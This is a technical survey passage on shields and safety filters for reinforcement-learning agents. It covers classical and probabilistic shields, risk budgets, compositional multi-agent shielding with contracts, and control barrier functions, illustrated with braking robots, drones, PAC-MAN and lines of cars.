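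The designer must also decide what the shield does if the system is already in a dangerous state, perhaps because the model was wrong. Könighofer and colleagues suggest taking a predefined action, such as braking or landing, or permitting only the safest action. The pre-shield in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* permits whichever actions have the lowest probability of a violation.

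This rule can miss differences in how severe a crash would be. Suppose the braking robot is three cells from the wall at speed 3. It will crash whatever it does, so speeds 2 and 3 both have a crash probability of 1 and the rule permits both. But the robot hits the wall at speed 1 if it slows to 2 and then to 1, and at speed 3 if it doesn't slow down. A designer who cares about severity has to build it into the fallback separately.

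In an older design, the Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally runs the system, and a simple controller that engineers have verified serves as the fallback. A decision module switches to the simple controller before the system leaves the set of states that the simple controller can keep safe. Engineers analyse only this one fallback, so they don't have to solve a game over every possible strategy. This is useful for systems with continuous positions and speeds, and Könighofer and colleagues note that researchers have applied the design to such systems.

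Simplex can be less permissive than the shield. If its verified controller brakes the robot as hard as possible, Simplex protects the same region as the shield. But if the controller brakes gently and needs six cells instead of three to stop from speed 3, the decision module must block speed 3 unless the wall is at least ten cells away, whereas the shield permits it at seven.

Fighter aircraft use a similar arrangement, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), with a human pilot in place of the complex controller. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take in an automatic recovery and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If that path is about to meet the ground and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. It waits until the last moment because fighter pilots often fly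 low on purpose.

NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel will install Auto GCAS on its F-16s and that the system can save an aircraft whose pilot has lost consciousness. Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026) values the deal with Lockheed Martin at tens of millions of dollars. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will soon fit the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers too. Auto GCAS is a good precedent for taking control from a capable operator at the last moment, but it is weaker evidence for shields computed by solving a game, because its fallback is a single fixed manoeuvre.

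After an intervention, control has to return to the agent. Bloem and colleagues designed shields that deviate from the original system for at most *k* consecutive steps after a violation. If the system makes a second error during that recovery, the shield continues to enforce the rules but no longer minimizes its corrections.

Sometimes no such limit exists. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2016) describes a drone whose operator orders it to hover in a restricted zone that it must leave within two time steps. The shield sends it to a neighbouring waypoint, but the planning software keeps issuing commands as if the drone were still in the zone. The next waypoint may be unreachable from the drone's real position, so the shield has to correct that command too, and this can continue indefinitely. The paper's alternative shield ends the deviation as soon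 as the operator and planner make that possible, for instance by ordering the drone to wait somewhere.

A learned agent that observes its actual state at every step should mostly avoid this problem, because it chooses its next action based on the state the shield has left it in. An agent that commits to a long plan in advance may still run into it.

### How shielding affects learning

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in two grid worlds, a simulated car driving around a block, *Seaquest* and the water tank. The shields for the grid worlds, the car and the tank each took two seconds or less to compute. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In the water tank, agents reached the best policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one. In *Seaquest*, the shield prevented violations without changing the agent's score.

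Later demonstrations had similar results. In one, Könighofer and colleagues trained an agent to deliver packages by drone while avoiding a second drone, which they modeled as trying to collide with it. The shielded agent never broke the safety rule and learned the task much faster than the unshielded agent, which eventually earned a similar reward after many collisions.

In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, an agent had to cross a grid without being caught by a patrolling adversary. It earned 1 point for reaching the goal, lost 1 for being caught and lost 0.01 for each step. On average over five runs, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and persistently avoided the adversary. The unshielded agent never learned to evade the adversary effectively, so its reward stayed low throughout training.

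Shields seem to speed up learning mainly by letting the agent run long enough to find a reward, even by accident, and learn from it. In one of the mazes that Carr and colleagues used, an agent choosing actions at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With a shield, the random agent lasted about 47 steps and reached the goal.

The second grid-world study also shows how much easier shielding has become. Its MiniGridSafe library generates the environment model automatically, and a few lines of Python then compute the shield and attach it to a standard training program. But because the library derives the model from the environment itself, the two are certain to match. The experiments therefore show how a shield performs when its model is right, but provide little evidence about how hard it is to model a warehouse or a road correctly. The tool also lists every state individually, which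 restricts it to small problems. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best current methods can handle billions of states, but real applications may need far more.

Shields can also slow learning or lower the final reward. A strict shield may rule out the most rewarding behaviour. When Könighofer and colleagues added wind to their drone task, a shield that allowed no risk sent the drone on the longest route around a building, and the drone ended with a lower reward than under shields that allowed a small risk. They also point out that experiencing unsafe states can help an agent generalise, and that a restrictive shield may prevent it from exploring enough to find the best policy.

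In other tasks the shield makes little difference. Carr and colleagues describe a game in which the agent must reach an exit while evading a faster robot. The shield rarely had to block anything, since risky actions seldom led to a collision. An agent choosing actions at random reached the exit about 1% of the time without the shield and 8% with it. The shield kept the agent away from danger but did not direct it towards the exit, and it improved learning only slightly.

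### Removing the shield after training

An agent that trained safely under a shield has not necessarily learned to be safe. A pre-shielded robot has never tried speed 3 near the wall, so it has no experience of what happens. A post-shielded robot may be worse off, because if it received the replacement action's reward whenever it proposed speed 3, it has learned that proposing speed 3 works well. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore say that a post-shield must stay on after training. Even penalizing the robot for blocked actions does not guarantee that its final policy avoids those actions.

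The *Snake* experiments tested this. The agent's reward encouraged it to cut off its opponent, which meant getting dangerously close. During training, the informed shields subtracted 100 points for each action they blocked. The strict one blocked any action with more than a 1% risk of a collision, and the lenient one blocked any action with more than a 50% risk. Each trained policy then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one.

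| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict informed shield | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient informed shield | 741 | 925 |

With a shield in place, all four policies performed about equally well, and none lost a game through a collision. Without a shield, the agent that had trained unshielded did best, presumably because it had learned from its own crashes. The penalties helped only partly. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* suggests that this is because the penalties applied to actions that might lead to a collision several moves later, and such penalties may be harder to learn from than the collision itself.

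Adding a shield only after training worked for the deep neural networks, but not for a simpler agent in the same study, whose only input was the distance to the next apple. With the shield on, this agent won 96 of 100 games if it had also trained with the shield, and only 54 if it had not. It could not see a collision coming, so the losses during unshielded training probably distorted what it learned about apples.

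Carr and colleagues found that agents can learn to manage without a shield if it disappears gradually. They trained agents with a full shield for 1,000 episodes. Then they either switched it off at once or applied it with a steadily falling probability, and the agents continued to learn. The table gives the number of episodes with a violation, averaged over six tasks:

| | During training | After training |
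|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden removal | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual removal | 27 | 5 |

Here, agents were safer than those that had never had a shield even when their shield was removed suddenly, the opposite of the result in *Snake*. Two differences probably explain this. The unshielded agent in *Snake* learned the game well, whereas many of the tasks here gave rewards so rarely that unshielded agents struggled to learn at all. The agents here also kept training after losing the shield, so they could learn from their mistakes.

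Gradually removing the shield still left some violations and gave up the guarantee. Carr and colleagues recommend it for cases where the shield is overly cautious and a violation would be unfortunate but not dangerous. They add that an agent without a shield may be easier to verify, because the analysis doesn't have to include the shield. For a robot that could injure someone, that verification would have to succeed before the shield was removed.

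## Setting a limit on risk when absolute safety is out of reach

Suppose the floor in the braking example is wet, and at each step the robot has a 1% chance of skidding and keeping its old speed. If the robot is seven cells from the wall at speed 1 and keeps trying to stop, it will crash only by skidding seven times in a row, which has a one-in-a-hundred-trillion chance of happening. But the algorithm that computes the winning region ignores probabilities. Because a moving robot could skid all the way to the wall from any distance, the algorithm marks every state in which the robot is moving as dangerous, and the resulting shield never lets a stationary robot start moving.

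*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) calls a shield "classical" if it allows no risk of a violation. In one test, an agent optimizing only for reward had to cross a slippery 5-by-3 grid with a pit in it, and the classical shield permitted about 2% of its choices. In other tasks every policy carries some risk, so no classical shield exists. The alternative is a probabilistic shield, which allows a small chance of a violation.

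### Measuring the risk of an action

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, start from an MDP that describes everything relevant to safety. For each state *s*, a model checker computes r(s), the lowest probability of reaching a bad state that any policy can achieve from there. If *s* is bad, r(s) = 1. Otherwise

r(s) = minₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) · r(s′),

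where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to *s′*, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The winning region is the set of states where r(s) = 0, so a classical shield is the special case in which the limit on risk is zero.

The risk of an action is the average of r over the states it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. This is the chance of a violation if the agent takes the action now and makes the safest choice at every step afterwards.

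Jansen and colleagues count only violations within a fixed horizon. Over an unlimited run, a tiny unavoidable risk at each step often gives even the safest policy a violation probability of 1. Errors in the model also accumulate as the calculation extends further ahead.

The shield then needs a rule for turning risks into permissions. The simplest rule permits an action if its risk is at most some fixed number, but in a tight spot every action may exceed that number, leaving the agent with nothing to do. Jansen and colleagues therefore compare each action with the safest one available. Their δ-shield permits action *a* in state *s* when

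δ · risk(s, a) ≤ risk of the safest action in s.

If δ is 0.5, the δ-shield allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. The safest action is always allowed, so the agent always has at least one action available. But when the safest action has zero risk, the limit is also zero, and the δ-shield blocks every risky action, as a classical shield would. An additive version avoids this by letting the risk exceed the minimum by a fixed margin.

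Jansen and colleagues tested a δ-shield with a ten-step horizon on *PAC-MAN*, where the agent collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. In a small maze with one ghost, the agent won 84% of its training games with the shield and 4% without it. The shield raised the win rate from 4% to 40% with two ghosts and from 1% to 7% with three. With four ghosts in a large maze, the agent never won, with or without the shield, although its average score was higher with it. The ghosts could encircle the agent, and a ten-step horizon was too short to prevent this.

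### Small risks add up

Neither a δ-shield nor a fixed threshold limits the total risk of a run. Suppose the designer wants the probability of a violation over four steps to be at most 0.10. At each step the agent can choose A, which is always safe, or B, which fails with probability 0.08 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was.

When the agent proposes B, the shield calculates the risk on the assumption that the agent will choose A from then on. The result is 0.08, which is under the limit, so the shield permits B. At the next step it does the same calculation and gets the same answer. An agent that chooses B four times has a violation probability of

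1 − 0.92⁴ ≈ 0.28,

nearly three times the limit, and the shield has approved every step.

Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can lead to a violation with high probability. They mention a stricter test that assumes the worst possible choices after the current one. In this example, it would block every action at the first step, including A, because A followed by three Bs has a risk of 0.22. That figure is too pessimistic because it includes later choices that the shield could block.

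Another option is to divide the limit by the number of steps. A threshold of 0.025 per step keeps the total risk below 0.10, but it never permits B, even though an agent could choose B once and stay well within the limit. To allow this, the shield needs a record of how much risk the agent has already taken.

### Giving the agent a budget

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep that record by attaching a number to the current state. They call it a safety level, and it works as a budget: the highest probability of a violation that the agent may still incur from here on. The agent starts with the designer's limit. At each step it picks an action and also says what its budget will be in each state that might come next, subject to two conditions:

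- The next budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the states they belong to, must add up to no more than the current budget.
- No state's budget may be lower than r for that state, the lowest risk achievable there.

A bad state has r = 1, so it needs a budget of 1. Suppose the agent has a budget of 0.10 and chooses B, and let *x* be the budget it keeps if B does not fail. Then

0.08 · 1 + 0.92 · x ≤ 0.10, so x ≤ 0.02/0.92 ≈ 0.022.

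A second B would need a budget of at least 0.08, so the shield blocks it. The agent can still use the remainder, because the construction also allows random choices. It could choose B with a probability of up to 27% and A otherwise, and at that limit its total risk would be exactly 0.10. If it chooses A at the first step, it keeps the full 0.10 for later.

The agent can also shift its risk budget to where taking risk is most worthwhile. If an action leads to one of two rooms with equal probability, a budget of 0.10 can become 0.20 in one room and 0 in the other, provided the second room can be made perfectly safe.

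The guarantee follows from the first condition, under which the budget never rises on average. The budget starts at 0.10 and is 1 whenever a run ends in a bad state. If more than 10% of runs ended that way, the average budget would have risen above 0.10. The total risk is therefore at most 0.10, both during and after training, whatever the agent learns to do. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that the best policy under this shield earns as much reward as the best policy that respects the limit.

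Both results depend on r. The usual method for computing it starts with 0 for every state that isn't bad and repeatedly applies the formula above, so the numbers approach r from below and stopping early would underestimate the risk. The guarantee requires an algorithm that also gives upper bounds, and several exist. It also requires the true transition probabilities, which designers may have to estimate from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) address this problem.

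Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield in six simulated environments, with limits between 0.1% and 5%. The largest, a version of *PAC-MAN* with one ghost, had over 100,000 states even after they left out the coins. The shielded agents stayed within the limit throughout training and earned more reward than agents trained with two standard methods that build the safety constraint into the learning algorithm. The agents trained with those methods seemed to learn the constraint, but neither method produced a good policy in every environment.

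Learning was usually a little slower with a shield than without one, and much slower in a task where the agent had to get past a lake of lava. The unshielded agent immediately learned to go straight ahead, while the shielded agent had to discover that this was too risky and find the bridge.

### Why no shield is both safe and fully permissive

Designers would like to keep two properties of the classical shield. It is safe, meaning that every shielded agent stays within the limit, and fully permissive, meaning that it never blocks an agent that would have stayed within the limit anyway. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, some MDPs have no shield with both properties.

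The proof needs only five states. A robot enters a junction, and chance sends it left or right with equal probability. On either side it can act carefully, which is safe, or recklessly, which always causes a crash. The limit on the probability of a crash is 0.5. An agent that is reckless only on the left is within the limit, because it crashes with probability 0.5. The same is true of an agent that is reckless only on the right. An agent that is reckless on both sides always crashes.

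A fully permissive shield has to permit the reckless action when the robot is on the left, because the agent might be reckless only there. It has to permit the action on the right for the same reason. It therefore never blocks an agent that is reckless on both sides, so it isn't safe. Adding a random step before the junction extends the proof to other limits.

In any one run the robot visits only one side, and whether its action there is acceptable depends on what it would have done on the other side. The two corridors with the same record raised a similar difficulty, because responsibility for a collision depended on an action that A had not taken.

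The theorem applies to shields that treat the agent as a black box. A shield with access to the agent's policy could calculate the policy's total risk and interfere only when that risk was too high. Budgets avoid the theorem's limit in another way, by making the agent declare in advance how much risk it may take on each path. At the junction, an agent that will act recklessly if it goes left has to assign a budget of 1 to the left and 0 to the right before it knows which way it will go. This is how the construction by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues can be safe and still leave the best safe policy available. The agent has to learn to manage a budget, so an integrator who buys a finished agent from another firm probably can't use this method without retraining it.

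### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

For black-box agents, Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. They differ in what the shield assumes about the branches it does not see.

The optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have made the safest choices on the paths the shield did not observe. It keeps a running total of the extra risk the agent has taken on the observed path, weighting each choice by the probability of reaching that point. Once a proposed action would push the total above what the limit allows, the shield permits only the safest actions. It never interferes with an agent that stays within the limit, but it can let other agents exceed the limit.

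With actions A and B, the optimistic shield works well. The first B adds 0.08 to the total, and a second would add 0.92 · 0.08, for a total of 0.15, so the shield blocks it. Each step in that example can be survived in only one way, so the shield's total leaves out no unseen branches. At the junction, it leaves one out. A reckless action on either side adds 0.5 · 1 = 0.5, which is just within the limit. The optimistic shield therefore permits both, and an agent that is reckless everywhere always crashes.

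The pessimistic shield assumes the worst possible choices in the unseen branches and permits riskier actions only after the agent has acted safely. It guarantees that every agent stays within the risk limit. At the junction it permits only careful actions. In the four-step example it permits B only at the last step, after three As, when a single B can no longer take the total above 0.10.

A saturated shield is also safe, but permitting any further policy would break the limit. The junction has many saturated shields. One permits the reckless action only on the left, another only on the right, and others divide the risk by permitting it with a limited probability on each side. None is more permissive than the others, since each permits some safe policies that the rest exclude. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they give no general algorithm for computing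 one.

They do offer a way to get closer to one, using a log of what the agent does. The method starts from a shield that permits only the safest actions. For each entry in the log, it calculates the highest risk that any agent could reach if the shield also permitted the logged choice in that situation. If that risk stays within the limit, the shield permits the choice from then on. At the junction, a log that begins with a reckless action on the left produces a shield that permits reckless actions on the left but never on the right.

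The log can also grow while the agent is in use. This online version blocks a new risky choice the first time the agent proposes it, then checks it after the episode and may permit it in later ones. The shield is updated only between episodes because updating it partway through one would break the guarantee. Whether a robot went left or right, the update would permit it to be reckless on that side. Each updated shield would be safe on its own, but together the updates would again permit the agent that always crashes.

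### How much these shields permit

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on four tasks: the slippery grid with the pit, a battery-powered device that serves requests, and drone deliveries on a small and a large map. The table shows some results for agents that ignored safety. Each cell gives the probability of a violation and, in brackets, the share of the agent's choices that the shield permitted.

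| Task and limit | No shield | Classical | Additive threshold | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery grid, 10% | 12.5% | 0% (2%) | 0% (2%) | 10.0% (20%) |
| Battery, 5% | 47.9% | 0% (77%) | 47.9% (100%) | 5.0% (85%) |
| Small drone map, 20% | 24.0% | 0% (21%) | 24.0% (100%) | 20.0% (66%) |
| Large drone map, 20% | 91.2% | 0% (16%) | 13.9% (92%) | 20.0% (74%) |

The additive threshold often behaved either like a classical shield or like no shield at all. On the large drone map, it had lower risk and blocked fewer actions than the shield built from a log. But nothing guaranteed that result. On the same map, with a random agent and a limit of 5%, the risk was 10.1%.

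The pessimistic shield was safe but permitted almost exactly as many choices as the classical one. The optimistic shield permitted 97% of choices on the large drone map and let the risk reach about 59%, although the limit was 20%. In practice, only the shields built from logs reliably used the risk the designer had allowed without exceeding it.

The shields in the table used logs of a million steps, though 40,000 were usually enough to get close to the final result. The online version was only slightly less permissive than the version built in advance. It handled at least 700 decisions a second, compared with over 2,000 for the classical shield, and needed up to about 430 megabytes of extra memory.

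These shields also depend on the agent repeating the same histories. With the random agent on the small drone map and a limit of 20%, the shield built from a log permitted 72% of choices, no more than the classical shield, presumably because a random agent seldom repeats a history. A simpler version that uses only the current state permitted 81%, because what it has learned about a state applies to every history that leads to that state. For the reward-seeking agent on the same map, however, ignoring the history cut the share of permitted choices from 66% to 24%.

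### Choosing the limit, the horizon and what to exclude

A limit on risk means little unless the designer specifies the period it covers. Jansen and colleagues suggest that a sensible rule for an autonomous taxi might cap the probability of a collision at 0.5%. If that cap applied to each trip, a taxi making 20 trips a day could average one collision every ten days without breaking the rule. Whoever chose the figure might then be held responsible.

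Lowering the limit can make a shield block far more of an agent's choices. For the reward-seeking agent on the slippery grid, the shield built from a log permitted 97% of choices at a limit of 20%, 20% at a limit of 10%, and only 2% at a limit of 5%, the same as a classical shield. The agent's risk without a shield was 12.5%, so it needed no correction at a limit of 20%, but the shield still blocked about 3% of its choices.

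Jansen and colleagues also suggest loosening a δ-shield temporarily when the agent stops making progress, then restoring it once progress resumes. This can free an agent that an overcautious shield has blocked. But the agent then takes its greatest risks when it is already in difficulty, and the total risk is still unbounded.

Whether a shield can meet the limit depends on the horizon. If every step carries an unavoidable risk of 0.1%, the risk over 100 steps is about 9.5%, so a limit of 10% is just possible. Over 1,000 steps the risk is 63%, and no shield can meet the limit. The designer could instead apply the 10% limit separately to each block of 100 steps, but the total risk over ten blocks could then be up to 65%.

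A longer horizon also takes longer to compute. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) reports that in the game *Snake*, looking 20 steps ahead took less than a second on average and about three seconds at worst. Near 30 steps, the average was over ten seconds and the worst cases took minutes. The paper calls that acceptable for factory robots whose tasks last minutes, but it would be far too slow for a car.

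A short horizon is quicker to compute but can miss traps, as it did in *PAC-MAN*. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) address this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* by rating whole manoeuvres, such as driving to the next junction. A neural network learns from experience how likely each manoeuvre is to finish safely, so the designer doesn't need a full model of the environment. A manoeuvre consisting of four Bs would be rated 0.92⁴, or 72% safe, which reflects the accumulated risk that a step-by-step test misses.

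In a simulated city where pedestrians blocked the shortest route during school hours, this method reduced violations during training by 87% compared with an agent that chose among the same manoeuvres without a shield, and by 83% compared with an agent trained under a safety constraint. The method makes unsafe manoeuvres less likely but does not rule them out, and risk can build up from one manoeuvre to the next. It is a reasonable choice when no good model exists and occasional violations are tolerable.

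Heck and colleagues' theorem means that a designer who insists on safety for a black-box agent may have to exclude some policies that would have been safe. When the shield is built from a log, the order of the entries determines which policies are excluded. Heck and colleagues warn that permitting a less useful choice early can use up allowed risk that a more useful one would need later, and they suggest filtering the early entries through another shield. The order may affect more than usefulness. If left and right at the junction were two neighbourhoods, the first reckless action in the log would determine which of them bore all the risk.

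## Dividing the duty to avoid harm among several agents

A shield on one agent has to account for anything the other agents might do. In the original corridor, this leaves robot A with no permitted action, even though two of the four joint actions are safe. A shield that controlled both robots could rule out a collision by permitting only "both left" and "both right".

### One shield for the whole team

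ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) describe a central shield of this kind in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. They compute it by solving the same game as before, with the whole team as a single player. At each step, the shield checks the agents' proposed combination of actions. If it is unsafe, the shield substitutes a safe combination that changes as few agents' actions as possible, and each agent whose action it changes receives a penalty to learn from.

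Requiring a shield to change as few actions as possible doesn't always determine which agent's action it changes. In one example, a blue and an orange robot stand in neighbouring cells of a row, with orange on the right. Blue proposes to stay and orange proposes to move left, into blue. The shield makes orange stay and penalises it. But if the cell to blue's left is free, the shield could also prevent the collision by moving blue there and penalising blue instead. Either correction changes only one action, so an arbitrary tie-break can determine which robot learns to give way.

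The computation needed to construct a central shield grows exponentially with the number of agents. If nine cars each choose among three accelerations, there are 3⁹ = 19,683 joint actions to consider in every state, and the number of joint states grows exponentially too. A central shield also needs every agent's state and proposed action at every step, and its corrections have to arrive before the agents act. If the shield or its network fails, the whole team loses its protection at once.

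ElSayed-Aly and colleagues reduce the computation needed by dividing the joint state space among several smaller shields, which agents join and leave as they move. Both the single shield and the smaller ones kept agents safe in six simulated tasks, but the smaller ones could handle more agents. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, object that dividing the space saves little computation unless very few agents ever interact. They give each agent its own shield, which is computed in advance and needs no communication at runtime.

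### A line of cars

The main example is a line of ten cars, numbered from the back. The environment controls car 10, at the front. Every second, each of the other nine picks an acceleration of −2, 0 or 2 m/s², knowing only its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. Every gap must stay above 0 and below 200 metres. If two cars touch, both are damaged and stop.

Under the obvious division, each car is responsible for the gap in front of it, and a shield exists for car 1 but not for car 2. Car 1 might hit car 2 whatever car 2 does, and once car 2 is damaged it can no longer control the gap in front of it. For example, the car ahead could reverse into it. Letting car 2 observe the gap behind it doesn't help, because it still can't control car 1.

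Brorholt and colleagues get round this with assume-guarantee reasoning, a technique for proving a large system safe one component at a time:

1. Compute a shield for car 1 that keeps its gap within the limits, assuming nothing about the other cars' shields.
2. Remove from the model every move that would break car 1's guarantee. Compute car 2's shield in the model that remains, where car 1 never hits it.
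3. Remove the moves that would break car 2's guarantee as well, and continue up the line.

Let φᵢ be the rule that agent *i* must enforce. Agent *i*'s shield must guarantee φᵢ in a model where φ₁, …, φᵢ₋₁ already hold. Brorholt and colleagues prove that if all these shields exist, and together they always leave at least one joint action available, the whole system obeys every φᵢ. The proof works because each agent's model includes every behaviour that the earlier agents' shields permit.

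The fixed order matters because if the proofs for car 1 and car 2 each relied on the other car's guarantee, both guarantees could be false.

The separate shields were much faster to compute than a central one. For three cars, with the maximum gap cut to 50 metres to make the problem smaller, the central shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. With the full 200 metres, Brorholt and colleagues stopped the central computation after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. A single car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and they reused it for all nine cars because the cars are alike.

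The method needs someone to choose the local rules, a task Brorholt and colleagues call an art. In their second example, ten chemical production units pass material to one another and to two consumers. No tank may overflow, and units 9 and 10 must never run empty. Unit 9 cannot guarantee this alone because its outside supplier can't meet the consumer's peak demand. Brorholt and colleagues therefore required that no unit ever run empty, which is stricter than the original rule. Computing the shields then took less than a second.

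Separate shields avoid a single point of failure, but their guarantees still depend on one another. If car 4's shield fails, the proofs for cars 1 to 3 still hold, while those for cars 5 to 9 do not. Retraining car 4's policy does not invalidate the other proofs as long as its shield stays in place and its model remains correct.

Each policy's score was the total of the gaps its cars observed, so driving closer together gave a lower, better score. The best shielded policy scored 26,435, compared with 71,871 for random driving. A standard learning method without a shield reached 16,854 in its best run, but Brorholt and colleagues found that those cars were driving very close together and risking a crash. Many of the unshielded method's other policies scored over 100,000, mostly because of penalties for safety violations.

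### Searching for a contract

Separate shields can block useful teamwork. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) illustrates this with two agents that each choose 0 or 1, where only (1, 1) is unsafe and the team earns most from (1, 0). A central shield permits all three safe pairs. Separate shields that guard against every choice the other agent could make permit only (0, 0), so the team loses its best option. If agent 2 must always choose 0, agent 1's shield can permit both of its actions, which makes (1, 0) available again.

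Adalat and colleagues call a set of obligations, one for each agent, a contract. In the corridor, "A always swerves left" and "B always swerves left" would make a contract. Their method searches for contracts automatically:

- List candidate obligations for each agent, up to a limit on the length of the formulas, and combine them into contracts.
- Discard any contract whose obligations, taken together, don't entail the global rule.
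- Translate the remaining obligations into automata and combine them with the environment model. Remove any state that breaks an obligation or has no suitable lists of permitted actions. The lists, one per agent, are suitable if every combination of choices from them leads only to states that have not been removed. Repeat until no more states drop out.
- Certify the contract if the starting state remains, and give each agent its own list.

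The joint check covers the whole contract at once, so the obligations can depend on one another in a circle. Suppose two robots carry a table, and each must keep its own end off the floor. Neither can guarantee this if the other lets go, so a proof that takes the robots in order cannot start with either one. The joint check succeeds if the robots have actions that together keep the table up.

During training, another algorithm tries the certified contracts and favours those that earn the team more reward. It switches contracts only between episodes. Every contract it can choose has already passed the safety check, so a poor choice reduces the team's reward without compromising safety.

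In one test task, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through to a goal. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. A separate shield must account for the possibility that the holders walk away, so it never lets the runner enter a doorway. A certified contract obliges the holders to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, so the runner's shield can let it through.

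Adalat and colleagues ran six tasks, with these results from the search:

| Task | Contracts tried | Contracts certified | Do ordinary separate shields exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line of cars | 12,001 | 22 | Yes |
| Railway routing | 4,097 | 337 | Yes |
| Foraging | 4,097 | 390 | Yes |
| Routing on a grid | 4,097 | 81 | No |
| Warehouse robots | 1,369 | 16 | No |
| Pressure plates | 2 | 1 | No |

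Where ordinary separate shields existed, agents with contracts earned more reward than agents with those shields, and came close to a centrally controlled team with a central shield. The last three tasks are stronger evidence for the method, because separate shields could not enforce their global rules without a contract. But the tasks had only two or three learning agents, and the contract search in the pressure-plate task considered just two contracts, so it isn't clear how well the search would work for a large fleet.

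Each agent must also be able to work out its current list from what it observes. Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, show how much a limited view can hinder agents. Two agents moved at random on a 4-by-4 grid with nine obstacles. Without a shield, they collided in 73% of runs. Two kinds of local shield eliminated collisions without communication. With the stricter one, the agents mostly stayed where they were, and both reached their targets in only about 5% of runs.

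The more permissive shield raised this to 93% when the agents could see two cells in each direction. When they could see nothing around them, the figure fell to 30%, and in 33% of runs the shield at some point had no action to offer. With three agents, this happened in 41% of runs when they could see one cell and in 2% when they could see two. A fleet with poor sensors would therefore need a good fallback as well as a shield.

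### Safety filters for continuous motion

Listing states and actions suits grids better than robots with continuous positions and speeds. For these, engineers often use a control barrier function, which gives each state *x* a number b(x) that is at least zero when the state is safe. If a control input *u* makes the state change at the rate f(x, u), the input must satisfy

∇b(x) · f(x, u) + α(b(x)) ≥ 0.

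The first term is the rate at which *b* changes. The function α is increasing, with α(0) = 0, so *b* can fall quickly when it is large but only slowly near zero. At zero it cannot fall at all, so a system that starts safe stays safe. *b* is a control barrier function only if there is always an available input that meets the condition.

Suppose a robot can set its speed *u* directly and is *d* metres from a wall. Let b = d and α(b) = b, with time in seconds. Since *d* falls at the rate *u*, the condition becomes −u + d ≥ 0, or u ≤ d. The robot may approach at 5 m/s from 5 metres away, but only at 1 m/s from 1 metre away. A real robot controls its acceleration, so engineers use a version of the condition that takes further derivatives of *b*.

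A safety filter uses this condition to correct an agent's proposed input as little as possible. It finds the input *u* that minimises

‖u − u_des‖²,

where u_des is the input the agent wants, subject to the barrier condition. If the robot is 2 metres from the wall and proposes 3 m/s, the filter reduces the speed to 2 m/s. If it proposes 1 m/s, the filter changes nothing. For many systems a computer can solve this problem quickly at every step.

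Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung (2024) note in *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions* that a valid *b* is often hard to find, and that engineers may instead pick a plausible function and let the filter break the condition slightly when no input satisfies it. This keeps the filter running but gives up the guarantee.

### Two robots that must brake together

With several agents, the barrier condition usually limits their combined effect. Remy and colleagues add a weight γᵢ for each agent and minimise

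Σ γᵢ ‖uᵢ − uᵢ,des‖²

subject to the shared condition, with weights that sum to 1. A larger weight makes it more costly to change that agent's input, so the agent contributes less.

Suppose two robots are driving towards each other at constant speed and must together brake by 3 m/s². If they brake by a₁ and a₂, the filter minimises γ₁a₁² + γ₂a₂² subject to a₁ + a₂ ≥ 3. (Remy and colleagues also include small terms that this example leaves out.) At the best solution γ₁a₁ = γ₂a₂, so

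a₁ = 3γ₂ / (γ₁ + γ₂) and a₂ = 3γ₁ / (γ₁ + γ₂).

Suppose two robots must brake by a combined 3 m/s². With equal weights, each must brake by 1.5 m/s². With weights of 0.8 for the first robot and 0.2 for the second, the first must brake by 0.6 m/s² and the second by 2.4 m/s². If the second robot does not brake, the pair falls 2.4 m/s² short, compared with 1.5 m/s² under equal weights.

A designer could instead require each robot to brake by the full 3 m/s². The pair would then be safe if one robot failed, but when both worked they would brake by a combined 6 m/s², twice what they needed. Dividing the braking avoids this excess but gives up the redundancy.

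*Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation* (2026) makes one robot in each pair enforce the whole safety condition. The other robot doesn't have to help, but the proof that the two never collide assumes that it accelerates towards the first robot no harder than the first robot estimates.

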